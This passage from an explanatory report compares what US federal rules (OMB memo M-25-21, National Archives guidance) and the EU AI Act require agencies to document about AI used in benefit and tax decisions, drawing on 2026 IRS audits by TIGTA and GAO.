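At half an hour per decision, two people who each decide 400 cases spend 400 hours in total, or ten weeks of one person's time. The drill also shows how many people the agency would need if it had to decide claims without the system. At that rate one person decides 80 claims in a 40-hour week, so an office with 5,000 claims a week would need 63 trained people. If it has six, it depends on the system however good its records are, and it should at least plan which claims those six would decide first.

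### What US rules require agencies to write down

US federal agencies already have to document their AI, mainly under a 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI used in decisions on federal benefits is high-impact, even if a human reviews the decision at the end.

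An agency has to test such a system before using it and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs and a schedule for reassessment. It must also include comments from a reviewer who didn't help develop the system and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. The agency must monitor the system for changes after deployment. If the agency can't inspect a supplier's model, it has to test the model by other means, such as sending it questions and observing the answers. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the AI.

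An agency could do all of this without writing down a single decision rule. M-25-21 doesn't require a list of the rules or the legal authority for each one, and it lets the agency choose who decides the answers to its test cases. It also doesn't specifically require the agency to keep each version of a prompt, although it calls for "proper system and use documentation". Small pilots are exempt, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that the requirement would increase risk or seriously impede critical work.

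The memo binds only federal agencies, so it doesn't cover Nevada's appeals tool. It also excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", which describes most COBOL programs. A federal agency that replaced its old benefit program with a trained model would have to assess the model, but it would have no duty under this memo if it kept running the old program, including the unexplained $12.

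OMB's December 2025 memo on language model contracts, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to require suppliers to comply with principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A company that resells another developer's model may have to disclose the system prompts, filters and extra training it has added, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). These disclosures could help an agency reconstruct the instructions its model was given, although OMB wants them in order to check for bias. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

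Agencies also publish a yearly inventory of their AI, but it doesn't list every place where rules might be found. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify some uses of ordinary commercial products together instead of listing each one, unless the use is high-impact.

M-25-21 was still the standard in the autumn of 2026. The Department of Homeland Security cited it when revising its AI directive that September, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The department forbids staff to deny a government benefit solely on the basis of an AI's output. The revision lets its chief AI officer waive even that ban, within the law and governmentwide policy, if the officer documents the technical and operational reasons. Such a waiver would be a policy rule, so anyone reconstructing how the department decided cases would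 need a copy.

### Are prompts official records?

Federal records law may not fill the gap, because it protects only material that meets the legal definition of a record. In August 2026 the National Archives explained how the law applies to AI inputs, outputs, data, audit trails and software in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Using AI does not "in and of itself" create a federal record, according to Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. An agency has to decide whether each kind of material meets the definition. If it does, the agency may dispose of it only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved.

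This is reasonable for an employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an email, but it's riskier for a prompt used to decide claims, because an engineer may think of that prompt as a setting, not a record. Agencies should decide in advance to class every prompt and manual that affects a decision as a record, including old drafts that were used.

Australia similarly lets its agencies decide, according to risk, which AI prompts and outputs to keep. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* explains this approach and warns that AI systems generally lack adequate functions for managing records. An agency that relies on its supplier's chat history may therefore have no proper archive.

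### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. It makes exceptions for narrow tasks that don't materially influence the decision. An amendment postponed the high-risk duties for benefit systems until December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

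The Act requires more technical detail than OMB does. The provider, who develops the system or has it developed, must describe the system's general logic, its main design choices and the reasons for them, its data, and the changes made over its life. The provider must also keep dated, signed test reports and hold the documentation for ten years. Public bodies that use the system must assess its effect on fundamental rights. People significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

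| What an agency should hold | OMB's M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule, with its legal authority | Not required | Not required; the provider describes the system's general logic |
| Cases with answers settled by people | Testing required, but the agency chooses the method | Signed test reports, held by the provider |
| Exact model, prompt and manual | Only general documentation | The provider records versions; the agency need not hold the model |
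| Log tying rule changes to tests | Reassessment after a significant modification | The provider records changes to the system |

The main gap in the EU rules is that an agency that buys its system receives instructions for use, while the full technical file stays with the provider. The agency must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if other law requires it. Idaho's recipients sued over their budgets in 2012 and were still in court in 2025. An agency should keep its logs at least until the last possible appeal has ended.

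The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. As a result, neither OMB's nor the EU's AI provisions require an agency to document the rules of its old systems, however many people those systems affect.

Agencies can fill many of these gaps through contracts. OMB's companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, requires agencies to bring together legal, technical, privacy and operational staff when they plan a purchase, and it addresses dependence on a single supplier, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*. Those staff could insist on a fixed model version, a year's notice before it is retired and a full export of prompts and decisions. They would have much less influence after the agency signed.

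### What auditors found at the IRS in 2026

The IRS is a useful test of documentation duties because it has written policies and auditors who check them. Its February 2026 manual on AI requires staff to record which official approved each operational use and when. A team from several business units must review the safeguards on high-impact uses before an official accepts the risk (IRS, 2026).

In September, TIGTA reported on five high-impact AI uses that help the IRS choose which tax cases to work on. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Four of the five had no testing documentation. The fifth had records of its testing, oversight and change management, so the IRS was able to meet the standard.

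Program managers and data scientists told the auditors that they had checked the data and judged it fit for use, but hadn't written the checks down. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that managers agreed documentation would help but had not made it a priority. Even if the staff did the checks, a successor can't repeat an undocumented check, and an auditor can't confirm that it happened.

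The missing records concerned the quality of the data, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone tested the models' choices. TIGTA also examined only five uses, out of 225 in the IRS inventory in December 2025, so the four-in-five figure may not hold across the agency. Still, the choice of data can hide a rule. All five uses drew on the agency's Compliance Data Warehouse, whose internal web page advises users not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions (ExecutiveGov). If a field in the warehouse is out of date, a model may select taxpayers for a reason that no longer applies to them.

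GAO's March 2026 audit helps to explain why records fall behind. The IRS had lost many of the people who built and oversaw its AI, and a hiring freeze prevented it from replacing them. It had also not worked out which AI skills it needed. The remaining staff could find it hard to tell whether some projects were active, paused or cancelled, and more than a quarter of the entries in the inventory did not explain how the project would benefit the agency. The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations.

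Restoring staff numbers wouldn't by itself bring this knowledge back. Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*, reports that TIGTA considers the IRS's headcount consistent with historical levels, but also found that the cuts happened quickly and led to "the departure of many experienced employees". New employees can run a model on their first day, but they won't know why a predecessor left out a group of taxpayers unless the predecessor wrote down the reason.

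The IRS said it had introduced standard data quality checks in July 2026 and would complete the missing impact assessments by November. Those assessments will follow M-25-21, so they should record each system's purpose, data, risks and responsible official. The IRS would also have to write a list of rules, which nobody has ordered it to do, to learn which facts make a model pick one tax return over another and whether the law supports using them.
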